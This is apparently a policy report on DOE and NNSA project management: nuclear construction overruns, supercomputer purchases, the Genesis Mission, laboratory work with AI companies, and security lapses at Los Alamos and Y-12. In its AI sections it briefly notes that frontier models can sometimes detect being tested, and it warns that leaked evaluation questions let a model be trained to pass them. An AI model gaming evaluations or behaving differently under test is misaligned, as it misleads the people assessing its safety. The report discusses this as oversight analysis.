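NNSA wrote a plan with 20 corrective actions and had completed 19 by July 2025. The contractor now needs federal consent to draw on its management reserve and must report its performance against both the 2018 baseline and the new one. NNSA also changed the contractor's incentives to put more weight on schedule than on cost.

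The unfinished action concerns the tasks without budgets, which were central to the reporting problem. A review in December 2024 found that earned value methods could directly measure only about 30 percent of the remaining work. The reviewers also considered the contractor's plan to finish starting up the plant by July 2029 unrealistic. They thought the official date of January 2032 might still be achievable with enough reserves. By April 2025, the shared accounts were already on course to exceed the new baseline by $64 million.

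DOE has spent decades writing plans to fix its projects, but its officials say this is the first project on which the department will formally review whether the corrective actions worked.

The new baseline may be too low. NNSA proposed $10.3 billion, which it gave a 50 percent chance of being enough. DOE's independent reviewers put the cost at $10.5 billion with 95 percent confidence, and the Deputy Secretary approved $10.35 billion with 70 percent confidence. NNSA officials said that a tighter target would push the contractor to do better. But the confidence levels look far too precise. Only $200 million, about 2 percent of the cost, separated the 50 percent estimate from the 95 percent estimate, and the project had just exceeded an 85 percent estimate by $3.85 billion.

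The contractor completed the project's support building in September 2025, three months before its original deadline. It cost $176 million, $6 million less than the revised baseline but 26 percent more than the original one.

### A plant that doubled in price before it had a baseline

NNSA is building a plant at Savannah River to make at least 50 plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, each year from 2036. In June 2021 it approved a preliminary cost range of $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion for the whole project. By the time of its fiscal 2026 budget request, it expected the main building alone to cost more than $22 billion, according to GAO.

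The main building still had no baseline then. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026) reports that it received one in October 2026. The $23.5 billion figure is 112 percent above the top of the 2021 range and 241 percent above the bottom, but the official overrun is zero because overruns are measured from the new baseline.

The new baseline could make NNSA's overall record look better even though it saves no money. If nothing else changed, adding this building to the 16 projects in GAO's table would lower the combined overrun from 34 percent to 13 percent.

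NNSA had changed the design to leave space for future work and to keep the failure of one machine from stopping production. It had also moved three other projects into the main building's budget, though the 2021 cost range for the whole project already covered that work. The contractor struggled to hire qualified design engineers and missed its performance targets. Bids for gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium, were about 40 percent higher than planned.

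In October 2024 the department also relaxed its rules for the plant, letting NNSA set the baseline with 60 percent of the design complete, instead of the usual 90 percent, and start some construction before then. NNSA approved ten early packages of work and purchases worth about $3.1 billion. Energy Secretary Wright's March 2025 memorandum was a separate decision that loosened reviews only for cheaper projects.

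Officials said the usual process can take about a year and that starting early let them do low-risk work sooner. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, argue that NNSA is bypassing financial oversight and cutting corners on safety to speed up production. The record gives some support to their complaint about oversight. In May 2025 the contractor submitted cost information too incomplete for independent estimators to use. But NNSA asked for a second submission, by which time it expected the design to be closer to 90 percent complete.

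As at Savannah River, costs have grown at Y-12, where a lithium plant had a preliminary cost range of $871 million to $1.5 billion. Officials now say it could cost more than $6 billion, and they blame a poor early design that didn't fully account for the hazards of the material, the utilities available at the site or the building codes. NNSA plans to reduce the plant's scope. If the smaller plant ends up within its eventual baseline, it will count as a success in the overrun figures.

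### Two older plants

The Savannah River pit plant will occupy the unfinished building of an earlier failed project. In 2007 DOE began building a plant there to turn surplus weapons plutonium into mixed-oxide fuel for power reactors, with a baseline cost of about $4.8 billion. By 2016 the department estimated that the plant would cost about $17 billion and take until 2048. The contractor disputed that estimate, but DOE canceled the project in 2018 after spending nearly $6 billion. In 2012 it had already abandoned a related plant for taking pits apart, after spending $730 million on the design.

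Canceling the fuel plant was probably better than finishing it at that price, especially since DOE had a cheaper plan to dilute and bury the plutonium. But DOE did not cancel it until 11 years after construction began. Canceled projects also drop out of later overrun totals, even though the government got little for its money.

At Hanford, DOE hired Bechtel in 2000 to build a plant that would turn radioactive waste from underground tanks into glass. The plant was supposed to cost $4.3 billion and be ready by 2011. DOE raised the estimate to $12.3 billion in 2006, and it has risen again since. Builders started before the engineers had finished the design, and unsolved technical problems, including how to keep the thickest waste mixed and prevent hydrogen from building up, later stopped work on major parts of the plant. It began making glass from the less radioactive waste in October 2025,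 but the part for the most dangerous waste is still unfinished. Hanford's problems suggest that starting construction early on NNSA's pit plant at Savannah River is risky, although the pit plant's technologies had reached the maturity that DOE requires.

### The cost of cleanup

Cleaning up the old weapons sites costs far more than any of these buildings. According to GAO, the Office of Environmental Management estimated in April 2026 that its remaining work would cost $641 billion to $840 billion and could last until 2100. At the office's current spending of about $8 billion a year, and ignoring inflation, the work would take 80 to 105 years.

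This estimate is a forecast of future spending, not an overrun. Much of the contamination dates from the Manhattan Project and the Cold War, before DOE existed. But the department is responsible for how well it plans the work. In March 2026, GAO found that expected costs for the office's most expensive ongoing activities, such as treating soil, had grown by about $75 billion since 2022, and that those for its largest construction and demolition projects had grown by more than $2 billion.

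Officials replied that they already knew about these increases and had included them in earlier estimates to Congress. They also said that some of the data was wrong. Headquarters and the sites had different figures for the same activities and couldn't easily reconcile them, so GAO couldn't fully explain why costs had risen.

GAO estimates that setting Hanford's remaining low-activity waste in grout instead of glass could save up to $210 billion. If that figure is roughly right, the choice of treatment affects cost much more than the contractor's efficiency does. Federal officials make that choice with state and federal regulators, who have to be convinced that grout is safe.

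### What caused the overruns

Contractor management is the most common explanation in GAO's account of the 16 projects. In Nevada, the contractor lacked experience with major construction and assumed that its crews would work faster than they did, which helped raise the cost of the tunnels by 48 percent. At Y-12, the contractor did not formally alert NNSA when it first became clear that the security perimeter would miss its baseline. GAO relied partly on NNSA's documents and officials for these explanations, and NNSA has an obvious reason to blame its contractors, but the contractors' mistakes are specific and well documented.

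First-of-a-kind nuclear engineering explains less of the overruns and delays than one might expect, but it clearly mattered for the X-ray machine, which will sit almost 1,000 feet underground in Nevada. NNSA waived a rule on testing new technology because meeting it would have essentially required building the whole machine. The project has risen in expected cost by 22 percent, and its first budget left out some of the work to connect and test the parts.

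The main building of the Uranium Processing Facility also depended on new technology, but the contractor had judged all three new processes ready by 2018, and none of the four root causes was a failure of that technology. The bigger difficulty was finding suppliers who could meet nuclear quality standards. Gloveboxes and furnaces arrived late, and the contractor had not included penalties for late delivery in key subcontracts.

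More ordinary projects overran too. The expected cost of the security perimeter, which is mostly fences, sensors and an entrance building, rose by 66 percent. Some of the increase came from working on an old weapons site, where other projects delayed access to the land and ground conditions differed from what planners had expected. But NNSA also blamed inadequate planning and a subcontractor's default.

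Changes in funding and scope are often outside a contractor's control. NNSA stopped work on the plutonium equipment project at Los Alamos for almost six years, from 2016 to 2022, and later added to its scope. It cut its request for the X-ray machine by $125 million in fiscal 2025 to pay for more urgent work, so the project team had to postpone major purchases. Several projects at Los Alamos also compete for space in the same plutonium building, so an overrun on one can cause an overrun on another. When NNSA gives priority to making pits, the other projects wait, and their costs rise because staff and equipment still have to be paid for.

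Weak federal oversight is harder to separate from the other causes because it usually makes an existing problem worse. Sometimes officials add to the delay themselves. In 2023 a federal engineer questioned the fire extinguishing system for the Nevada tunnels, and NNSA paused the design for four months while a committee decided that the system was suitable. Another NNSA office then objected to the cost, and the agency dropped the system in April 2025. The engineer was right to raise a safety concern, but NNSA took two years to settle the question.

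NNSA planned to review the X-ray machine's new baseline in May 2025, but officials moved the review to early 2026 because resignations at DOE headquarters had made it hard to assemble a team.

NNSA has not given Congress all the information the law requires about cost overruns. It must notify the defense committees when it expects a construction project to exceed its cost baseline by 25 percent or more. In September 2025, GAO found that seven of 14 projects had passed that threshold, but NNSA had sent notices for only two. Officials said they were preparing some of the others. NNSA had also sent explanations of the causes for only the same two projects, and neither explanation covered everything the law requires, such as whether unrealistic expectations or immature technology had contributed.

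## Supercomputers and AI projects at the laboratories

NNSA's overrun figures exclude supercomputers, the purchases that most resemble frontier AI work, because Order 413.3B doesn't cover them. According to GAO, laboratories don't report detailed figures on supercomputers to DOE's project database. GAO doesn't regularly publish supercomputers' delays and cost growth either. Most public information about them comes from DOE, the laboratories and the vendors, all of which have reasons to make the results look good.

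Even so, the dates are easy to check because it is clear whether a computer is running. The table compares the first dates and costs that DOE, NNSA or a vendor gave for four machines with what happened.

| Computer | Laboratory | Expected cost | Expected date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | More than $600 million | Delivery in 2021 | Set a speed record in May 2022 and opened fully to researchers in April 2023 |
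| Aurora | Argonne | $200 million, later more than $500 million | 2018, later 2021 | Opened to researchers in January 2025 |
| El Capitan | Livermore | $600 million | Classified use by March 2024 | Ranked first in the world in November 2024, before it began classified work |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | Part of a $1 billion deal | Early 2026 | Entered the world rankings in November 2026 |

### Frontier and the software project

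DOE's best result is Frontier, which in May 2022 became the first publicly ranked computer to exceed one exaflop, or a billion billion calculations a second. The team built it during the pandemic and a worldwide shortage of parts. When the team received a departmental award in January 2025, Geraldine Richmond, DOE's under secretary for science and innovation, said it had finished "a year ahead of schedule and $95 million under budget," according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Secretary's Honor Awards recognize ORNL teams*.

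She was presumably comparing Frontier with the project's formal baseline, which would have included reserves for problems. DOE had announced in May 2019 that Oak Ridge would receive the machine in 2021. By that standard, Frontier was roughly on time, though researchers waited until 2023 for full access. As with the Uranium Processing Facility, the result depends on the starting estimate, but the choice changes it by about a year at Oak Ridge and by billions of dollars at Y-12.

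The Exascale Computing Project paid mainly for software and didn't buy any of the big machines. DOE spent $1.8 billion on it over seven years, about three times what it expected to spend on El Capitan. Older scientific programs would have run badly on computers with tens of thousands of graphics chips, so some 100 teams and 3,000 researchers rewrote them and built the tools the programs needed. NNSA's weapons computing program and the Office of Science's computing program ran the project together, which DOE had never tried on this scale. The leadership team had 175 people from six laboratories.

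DOE managed the project under Order 413.3B, as it would a construction project, with a baseline, milestones, outside reviews and a numerical test. The test required at least half of 11 selected applications to perform 50 times better than they had on the department's leading machines when the project began. The project passed, although the test wasn't entirely independent because the teams helped define how DOE would score their own applications. It was still much stricter than the vague technical goals that caused trouble at the Spallation Neutron Source.

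This project may be the most useful precedent in DOE's record for a large AI testing program. The hard part was getting researchers at rival laboratories to agree on shared tools and deadlines, and a testing program spread over several laboratories would face the same problem.

### Aurora

In April 2015, DOE and Intel announced Aurora, a $200 million computer for Argonne, due in 2018 and based on an Intel processor that the company later abandoned. DOE kept Intel as the main contractor but asked for a much faster machine. In March 2019 it announced a new contract worth more than $500 million, with delivery in 2021. Intel then struggled to manufacture the graphics chips for the new design. Technicians installed the last of the hardware in June 2023, and the machine passed one exaflop in May 2024. Argonne opened it to researchers in January 2025, about seven years after the first target date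 and more than three years after the second.

Intel deserves most of the blame, but DOE twice chose a design that depended on a chip Intel had not yet made, and the second time it already knew the risk. Argonne had to buy a smaller computer from another company so that researchers could prepare their programs.

Taxpayers didn't bear the whole cost of the delay. In October 2021 Intel told investors to expect a charge of about $300 million in its federal business, which industry analysts linked to Aurora. In nuclear construction, by contrast, DOE normally reimburses the contractor when a supplier delivers a furnace late. The delay also left researchers without a machine they had planned around for years, a loss that no overrun figure includes.

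### How NNSA bought El Capitan

El Capitan simulates nuclear weapons, which the United States has not detonated in a test since 1992. NNSA estimated that a full, detailed simulation of one weapon would take 16 to 32 days on El Capitan, compared with 259 days on its predecessor, Sierra. GAO's *High-Performance Computing* (2021) examined the purchase in its second year. NNSA expected to spend $600 million on El Capitan, more than it had spent on its three previous big computers combined.

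Before spending that much, an agency is supposed to compare its options. The analysis for El Capitan considered five:

1. doing nothing
2. renting computing from a cloud company
3. upgrading existing machines
4. buying an ordinary commercial system
5. buying a new high-performance system

Livermore did the analysis itself, with help from Los Alamos and Sandia. NNSA policy forbade this, because the contractor that would manage the purchase and house the computer had an obvious interest in the answer. The team was made up entirely of technical staff, with no specialists in project management or cost estimating. GAO found that the criteria seemed to have been written to favor the new machine, and that the analysis listed risks for some of the other options but none for the preferred one.

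Officials admitted that they had regarded the exercise as a formality. They said they talked to vendors all the time and knew that only an exascale computer would meet their needs. They also argued that they were exempt, because DOE's head of acquisition management had ruled in a February 2018 memo, written after the laboratories drafted the analysis, that El Capitan was not a capital asset project and didn't have to follow Order 413.3B. GAO pointed out that the memo also recommended following other NNSA policies, which did require an independent analysis. NNSA generally agreed with GAO's recommendations for improvement.

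The officials probably reached the right answer, since in 2018 no cloud company was likely to offer an exascale machine for secret weapons work. Whether to rent or buy is a much more open question for AI, because companies already sell access to their models and chips in secure government clouds. Nobody independent checked the need for El Capitan, and a laboratory that wants a big new AI computer should not be the one to decide whether the government needs it.

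GAO was much more positive about how NNSA supervised the vendor, Cray, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise later bought. Livermore divided the contracts into 105 milestones and paid for each only after its staff had checked the work. By August 2020, it had paid $11.3 million for ten of them. Staff reviewed costs, progress and risks every month, and GAO found all five monitoring practices it examined fully in place. Its main complaint at this stage was that NNSA didn't keep its written plans up to date as the requirements changed.

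NNSA changed those requirements deliberately. It put off some design decisions until after it had signed the contract so that it could use chips that were not yet on the market. In July 2020 it changed the contract to get a much faster machine, which officials said added no cost. The original specification called for a theoretical peak of at least 1.5 exaflops, and the finished machine reached more than 2.7.

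El Capitan was late, however. In November 2020, NNSA planned to have it fully running on unclassified work by September 2023 and on classified work by March 2024. It entered the Top500, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers, in November 2024, when it had still not moved to classified work. That delay of at least eight months on a five-year purchase is small compared with the delays to projects at Y-12.

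### Why computers go better than plutonium plants

When NNSA buys a computer, the vendor does most of the difficult engineering in its own factories and hopes to sell similar equipment to other customers. The contract also limits what NNSA can owe, whereas at a uranium plant the government pays most unexpected costs. The two El Capitan subcontracts were capped at $105 million for research and $523 million for the machine, and NNSA expected to spend about $559 million of the $628 million total.

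NNSA could also end the contract at low cost, which makes it much easier to admit that a project isn't working. Cray was building three pilot systems, each closer to the final design, and NNSA scheduled a decision for February 2022 on whether to continue. By contrast, DOE spent 11 years building its mixed-oxide fuel plant before canceling it.

Supercomputer projects also benefit from practice. NNSA had acquired 13 major systems between 1996 and GAO's audit, roughly one every two years, so laboratory staff can apply what they learned from the last purchase, whereas almost nobody at Y-12 had built a uranium processing plant before. When a new computer is late, the old one usually keeps running. NNSA expected to keep Trinity and Sierra in service for an extra year to overlap with their replacements. It can also keep Building 9212 running while it waits for the new uranium plant, but only at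 much greater cost and risk.

This good record has limits. GAO's cost figures exclude site preparation, and Livermore needed a separate project of about $100 million to bring enough power and cooling to its computing center. Only a few companies can build such machines, as Argonne discovered. DOE has had the most practice at buying the machines, which may be the easiest part of hosting AI.

World rankings are a poor guide to a supercomputer's usefulness for AI. The Top500 measures how quickly a computer solves a large set of linear equations using very precise arithmetic. AI models need far less precision and are usually trained on graphics chips or similar accelerators. According to Shilov (2026), in *China's LineShine supercomputer dethrones US' El Capitan*, the Chinese machine that took first place in June 2026 sustained more than two exaflops without any graphics chips, which would make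 it an unusual choice for training a frontier model. El Capitan is also much smaller than the largest data centers that AI companies run. NNSA expected it to draw about 29 megawatts, while those data centers draw hundreds.

### Lux and the price of speed

DOE tried a faster way of buying its first computer dedicated to AI, Lux. On October 27, 2025, the chip company AMD (2025) announced Lux and a larger successor, Discovery, both for Oak Ridge, and said the laboratory would have Lux in early 2026. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* gave a less precise date for Lux, sometime in 2026, and listed Discovery for 2028.

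Lux was not live by early 2026, the date AMD had given, and AMD later said that it expected funded research projects to start on the machine in October. Lux entered the Top500 at number 14 on November 16 (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*), and four days later Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that it was live. It missed AMD's date by at least six months but met the laboratory's. Lux took about 13 months to go from announcement to working machine. Aurora took almost ten years and Frontier about three, though both were far larger for their time and depended on new technology, whereas Lux uses chips that AMD was already selling.

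The arrangement for Lux is unusual. AMD is investing in the machine alongside DOE, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood understands that AMD will also buy time on it from the laboratory at cost. If he is right, AMD is the machine's supplier, part investor and customer, which would make it hard to work out what the government paid and what it got. Lockwood also noticed that the first press release said Lux would use Oracle's cloud infrastructure, and that all mention of Oracle had quietly disappeared by around early 2026. Such changes are easy to make when DOE negotiates directly with a partner, and hard for outsiders to follow.

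### The Genesis Mission's first year

Lux belongs to the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order put DOE in charge of a single platform that would combine the laboratories' supercomputers and data with AI models. Scientists would use the platform to train models on scientific data and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, directs the mission. The mission's goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade.

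The order required DOE to identify at least 20 scientific and technological challenges within 60 days, and to demonstrate an early version of the platform on at least one of them within 270 days, or by August 21, 2026. DOE also had to list computing resources, choose data and models, and review the laboratories' robotic equipment by deadlines that fell between those two.

DOE exceeded the first target by choosing 26 challenges, ranging from nuclear energy to the security of AI tools. Gil said his teams were on track for the other deadlines and would present a minimum viable product (a basic, usable version) in 2026, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026). The department had unveiled the platform by the first anniversary, according to Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more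 funding* (2026). That satisfies the order only if the platform did useful work on one of the challenges, and DOE has given much more detail about money and partners than about scientific results.

Most of the year's measurable output was funding awards. Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, reported the first awards, totaling $320 million, in December 2025, just over two weeks after the order. The money went largely to national laboratories, including $30 million for Argonne. A $293 million competition followed in 2026, and DOE announced the first winners at a summit in Washington on July 22.

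AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) reports 278 winning projects involving 342 institutions, including 142 universities, 157 companies, 13 nonprofits, and 16 of the 17 national laboratories. One project on AI and nuclear energy got $60 million over three years, about a fifth of the total. The rest averaged less than $1 million each, enough to pay a small team for about a year but not to train a large model.

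In October, DOE added 12 larger awards worth $159 million, or about $13 million each, and six small ones. That brought the first year's total to 297 projects, according to DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). The larger projects include a virtual copy of a fusion machine, a bigger database of RNA structures and an AI system for running particle accelerators. Gil said the teams had already shown what was possible. But DOE made these awards only 11 weeks after the summit, far too soon for the first group's results to have influenced the choice.

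DOE picked 297 projects in a year, which is quick for a department that GAO has criticized for slow competitions. But the number of projects only measures how fast officials can give out money. The first real test of DOE's management will be whether it stops funding the projects that don't work.

Genesis also uses a different contracting model from the one behind most of DOE's management record. Laboratories do some of the work under their existing operating contracts, but universities and companies lead many projects under research awards. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, leads the fusion project, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology leads one on particle physics. This model lets DOE spread its risk across many projects, and even the $60 million nuclear energy award is small next to a major construction project. Its weakness is supervision, because federal officials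 have to follow hundreds of separate projects after a year in which the department lost more than a fifth of its employees.

### Who pays for Genesis

In December 2025, DOE announced agreements with 24 organizations, most of them technology companies, to collaborate on the Genesis Mission. At the July summit, Gil cited more than $800 million in contributions from members of the Genesis Mission Consortium, which DOE set up for partners outside government. By November the consortium had grown from about 40 organizations to about 70, and Wilkinson put industry's total commitment to the mission at $2.5 billion.

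Much of the $2.5 billion in commitments is computing time, access to models, and tokens (the units in which AI companies charge for using their models) rather than cash. Google's contribution, for example, was $40 million in tokens and cloud credits. Giving away spare computing costs a company less than the list price, and researchers who build their work around one company's models may become paying customers later. The credits are still useful, particularly to university teams that couldn't afford them. But DOE can't use them to pay staff or buy another company's product, so the commitments are worth less to the program than the same amount from Congress.

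Other federal agencies have joined. Wilkinson counted about 15, with more than $5 billion committed. AIP reported in July that the initiative would cover 20 agencies, and that the Defense Department alone expected to commit more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027. Such future funding depends on Congress.

The White House asked for $1.2 billion in fiscal 2027 for DOE's AI and quantum office, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft released in November would instead allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work in three DOE offices. Lawmakers had not settled the amount by early December, and the department was operating at the previous year's funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire on December 11. Gil told Wilkinson that the program was "limited by funding." He also said in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026)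 that he wants Congress to write the mission into law with bipartisan support.

Scientists also worry that Genesis is taking money from other research. In an interview with Zhang (2026) for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. Axios reported a broader complaint from some critics, who say the administration can't credibly promise to double scientific productivity while it cuts the agencies that fund science. Asad Ramzanali, a former chief of staff of the White House science office under President Biden, argued that Genesis should be part of federal research and not a substitute for it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*.

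The two sides may partly disagree about what "diversion" means. DOE paid for more than $250 million of awards from its own budget, and that money could not also fund experiments unrelated to AI. Whether this counts as diversion depends on what Congress intended the money for and which projects lost funding. A list of the grants that DOE reduced or declined to renew would settle most of the dispute.

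The department's data also offers less to build on than the 2024 Senate sponsors suggested when they praised it. Gil told Wilkinson that a "huge amount of effort" was still needed to make existing datasets usable by AI systems. That work is slow and unglamorous, but it would probably help the platform more than adding another round of partners.

### Working with AI companies

The laboratories' dealings with AI companies began before Genesis and are the most direct evidence about testing. The table gives the time from the first public step, or the start of work, to the latest known result.

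| Project | Start | Latest result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA and Anthropic: nuclear risk | April 2024 | Filter running on Claude, August 2025 | 16 months |
| Los Alamos and OpenAI: models on Venado | January 2025 | Models on a classified network, summer 2025 | About 7 months |
| Oak Ridge and AMD: Lux | October 2025 | Working machine, November 2026 | 13 months |
| Savannah River: private AI data center | April 2025 | Choice of developer, July 2026 | 15 months, with nothing yet built |

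NNSA's work with Anthropic is the only one of these that resembles the evaluations in the Senate bills. In April 2024, nuclear specialists began testing Claude, the company's AI model, in a top-secret environment to see whether it would reveal dangerous information about nuclear weapons. Anthropic had put that version on the market the month before.

The partners then built a classifier, a program that reads conversations with Claude and flags the worrying ones. NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that distinguish a dangerous nuclear question from a student's question about reactors, and Anthropic turned the list into several hundred artificial test prompts. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught about 95 percent of the harmful prompts without flagging any of the harmless ones. It also said the classifier was already running on some of Claude's traffic.

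This is a real result, and it depended on knowledge that only the government has. NNSA cleverly shared that knowledge as a list of warning signs, which can help a company without giving away a weapon design. The 95 percent figure deserves some caution because it comes from prompts that Anthropic wrote. In actual use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear news from the Middle East, and Anthropic had to add a second step that considered several conversations together. The results of the original tests remain secret, so outsiders can judge the filter but not how well NNSA evaluated the model.

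Anthropic released several new generations of Claude during the sixteen months of work. This mattered less for the classifier, which can screen conversations with any version, than it would for a test that had to be finished before each release. If a regulator required approval before release, NNSA would have to finish within weeks the kind of work that has so far taken it months.

Los Alamos has used AI models more than it has tested them. On January 30, 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that Livermore and Sandia can also use. By late that summer the laboratory had moved Venado, with OpenAI's models on it, to a classified network. The laboratory already had the computer, which had been running since 2024, and this probably explains much of the speed. The agreement shows that a laboratory and an AI company can get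 a commercial model, including its weights, into a classified building within a year. It isn't evidence that the model made weapons research better. (Moving weights also creates security risks, which the next section covers.)

DOE has also organized large trials of commercial models. On February 28, 2025, more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories tried models from OpenAI and Anthropic on problems from their own research. An event like that is an easy way to learn where the models are useful, but the scientists chose their own problems and there was no comparison group, so it was closer to a product demonstration than an evaluation.

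Two laboratories run their own testing programs. Oak Ridge opened its Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research in September 2023 to study how attackers can fool or corrupt AI systems. Its first partners included the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security. The center mainly does research and does not approve or reject models.

Livermore's Mjölnir AI Testbed is more practical. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), electricity companies and their suppliers can upload models that help run the power grid, and the testbed attacks them. It measures how likely each model is to behave unsafely, leak private data or keep working after part of it fails. Because the testbed runs the same attacks on every model, a utility can compare products before buying one. When DOE launched the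 testbed in April 2026, it gave no test results and did not say how many companies had signed up.

A laboratory is well suited to running the testbed because it can serve a whole industry without selling a competing product. But a model that forecasts electricity demand is small and does a narrow task. A frontier model can write code, use tools and sometimes detect that it is being tested, and the company that owns it may be unwilling to upload it to anyone else's computer. Livermore would need different methods, and probably different staff, to test a frontier model.

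### AI data centers on DOE land

DOE has a lot of land, some of it near power plants and strong grid connections. In April 2025 it named 16 sites where private companies might build AI data centers, and it aimed to have some of the centers running by the end of 2027. In July it chose four of the sites to go first: the Idaho laboratory, Oak Ridge, the old uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky, and the Savannah River Site.

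A year later, NNSA chose Amentum to develop an AI data center and energy project at Savannah River, according to a DOE announcement that AIP listed. Amentum had been half of the team that won the contract to run Pantex and Y-12 before the award was canceled. Before the data center can operate, the company still has to negotiate a lease, raise money, find customers and secure a power supply, and it had only 17 months left before DOE's target date. Securing power is usually the slowest step, particularly if the developer wants to build new generation on the site.

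Under the plan, companies would pay for and run these data centers, which protects taxpayers from the kind of overrun they faced at the pit plant a few miles away. DOE would therefore be mostly a landlord, with no more right to use the computers than any other customer unless it reserved capacity in the lease. A data center on federal land would not automatically give the government a place to test frontier models.

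## Security failures and conflicts of interest

A company that gave a national laboratory the weights of an unreleased AI model would rely on the laboratory to keep them secret, and the public would rely on it to judge the model fairly. Much of DOE's long public record of keeping secrets is bad. The department has almost never judged companies whose products its scientists use, so any assessment of its independence must rest mostly on the rules and on who would gain from a lenient result.

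### Los Alamos and the creation of NNSA

In 1995, US intelligence agencies reportedly received a secret Chinese document with designs similar to those of the W88, the newest American nuclear warhead. Investigators suspected a leak from Los Alamos in the 1980s. The affair became public in early 1999. That April, the agencies concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage and that this had "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*.

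The evidence about where the secrets had leaked from was much weaker. The FBI focused on Los Alamos and one suspect there, the Taiwan-born American scientist Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information but never with espionage. He spent nine months in jail before pleading guilty to a single count, and the judge apologized to him. By October 2000, the investigation had reportedly shifted to the Defense Department and its contractors.

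President Clinton asked his outside intelligence advisers, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, to examine security at the weapons laboratories. Over three months, a four-member panel led by former senator Warren Rudman and its staff interviewed more than 100 people and visited five sites. The panel wrote that DOE embodied "science at its best and security of secrets at its worst" (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1999). It found serious weaknesses in background checks, computer security, document control and counterintelligence (finding and stopping foreign spies), but few problems with fences and guards. It also thought that both the direst claims of damage and DOE's reassurances went beyond the evidence.

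The panel mainly blamed the way DOE divided responsibility. Headquarters, field offices and laboratories all had some authority over security, but none had enough to be held accountable for the result. Officials who disliked a reform could wait for the next Secretary of Energy to drop it, and DOE had had nine secretaries in 22 years. The panel recommended moving the weapons work to a new agency, either semi-autonomous within DOE or fully independent of it.

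Congress kept the new agency, NNSA, inside DOE under a law that President Clinton signed on October 5, 1999. The House Armed Services Committee's *NNSA Implementation Plan* (2000) attributes the law to "a major espionage scandal" and decades of mismanagement. But the law split counterintelligence, which it was meant to strengthen, between two offices. NNSA got its own office for its sites, while DOE's existing office wrote the policy for both agencies and carried it out only at DOE's other sites. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Reform at the Department of Energy*, some later studies questioned whether two offices could work well against foreign spies. DOE now has a single Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence.

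Security failures continued at Los Alamos. In 2000, two hard drives containing nuclear secrets disappeared and later turned up. Rudman complained that DOE had done little to follow his panel's advice, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000). In 2004, mishandled classified data and a laser accident closed the laboratory for seven months, which cost $370 million, as Gallo notes. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks thought missing in 2004 had never existed. The laboratory's records were so poor that it couldn't tell a theft from a clerical error, and this failing would be just as serious at a laboratory holding copies of model weights.

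DOE's reaction to the scandal also did some damage. John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense, led a commission on science and security at the laboratories. He wrote in *Science and Security at Risk*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, that he had expected to deal mostly with the security lapses and DOE's harsh response to them, but found that the vitality of the science was at risk. A similar crackdown would probably harm an AI testing team more, because its members could easily find better-paid work.

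### The break-in at Y-12

On July 28, 2012, three antinuclear protesters cut through the fences around the building at Y-12 that stores highly enriched uranium. They defaced the outside of the building before any guard saw them, though they didn't get inside. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year and had a reputation as one of the most secure sites in the country.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that guards had responded badly to the alarms and that important equipment was out of order, including a camera that had not worked for about six months. Managers had let a backlog of repairs build up and relied on temporary substitutes, such as sending a guard to look.

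NNSA had divided security between two contractors. One ran the plant and maintained its cameras and alarms, while the other employed the guards under a separate federal contract. The guards' employer raised many concerns about a new security system, but the plant operator's project manager deferred many of them as future improvements.

Federal officials at the site knew about the repairs but told the inspector general that under NNSA's contractor assurance system they could no longer intervene, as long as the operator had identified the faults and had substitutes in place. One official had been told to check whether the contractors accomplished the mission, not how they did it. The site office then sent headquarters favorable quarterly reports based on the contractors' self-assessments, and NNSA rated the site's security highly.

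The officials may have misunderstood the policy, but their account shows that when the government leaves security methods to the contractor, officials can know about broken equipment and still be unable to order repairs.

NNSA quickly put the guards under the plant operator's contract and demanded that the operator explain why it should keep that contract. The site added barriers and gave camera repairs higher priority. Putting one company in charge dealt with the split between the contractors, but the technical work was slower. In 2015 the inspector general found that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on upgrades without the comprehensive approach to managing its security systems that NNSA had required, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* by the watchdog group POGO.

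A smaller failure a few weeks after the break-in may be even more relevant to AI. An inspector found a copy of a security test in a guard supervisor's vehicle the day before some of the guards were due to take it. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Special Report* explains that someone had emailed the test to contractors for comment without detailed instructions to protect it. The inspector general partly blamed NNSA's "eyes on, hands off" approach to its contractors, according to Security Magazine. An AI evaluation can fail in the same way if the questions reach the company that makes the model. The company can then train the model to pass them, even by accident, and the result shows very little about what the model would do elsewhere.

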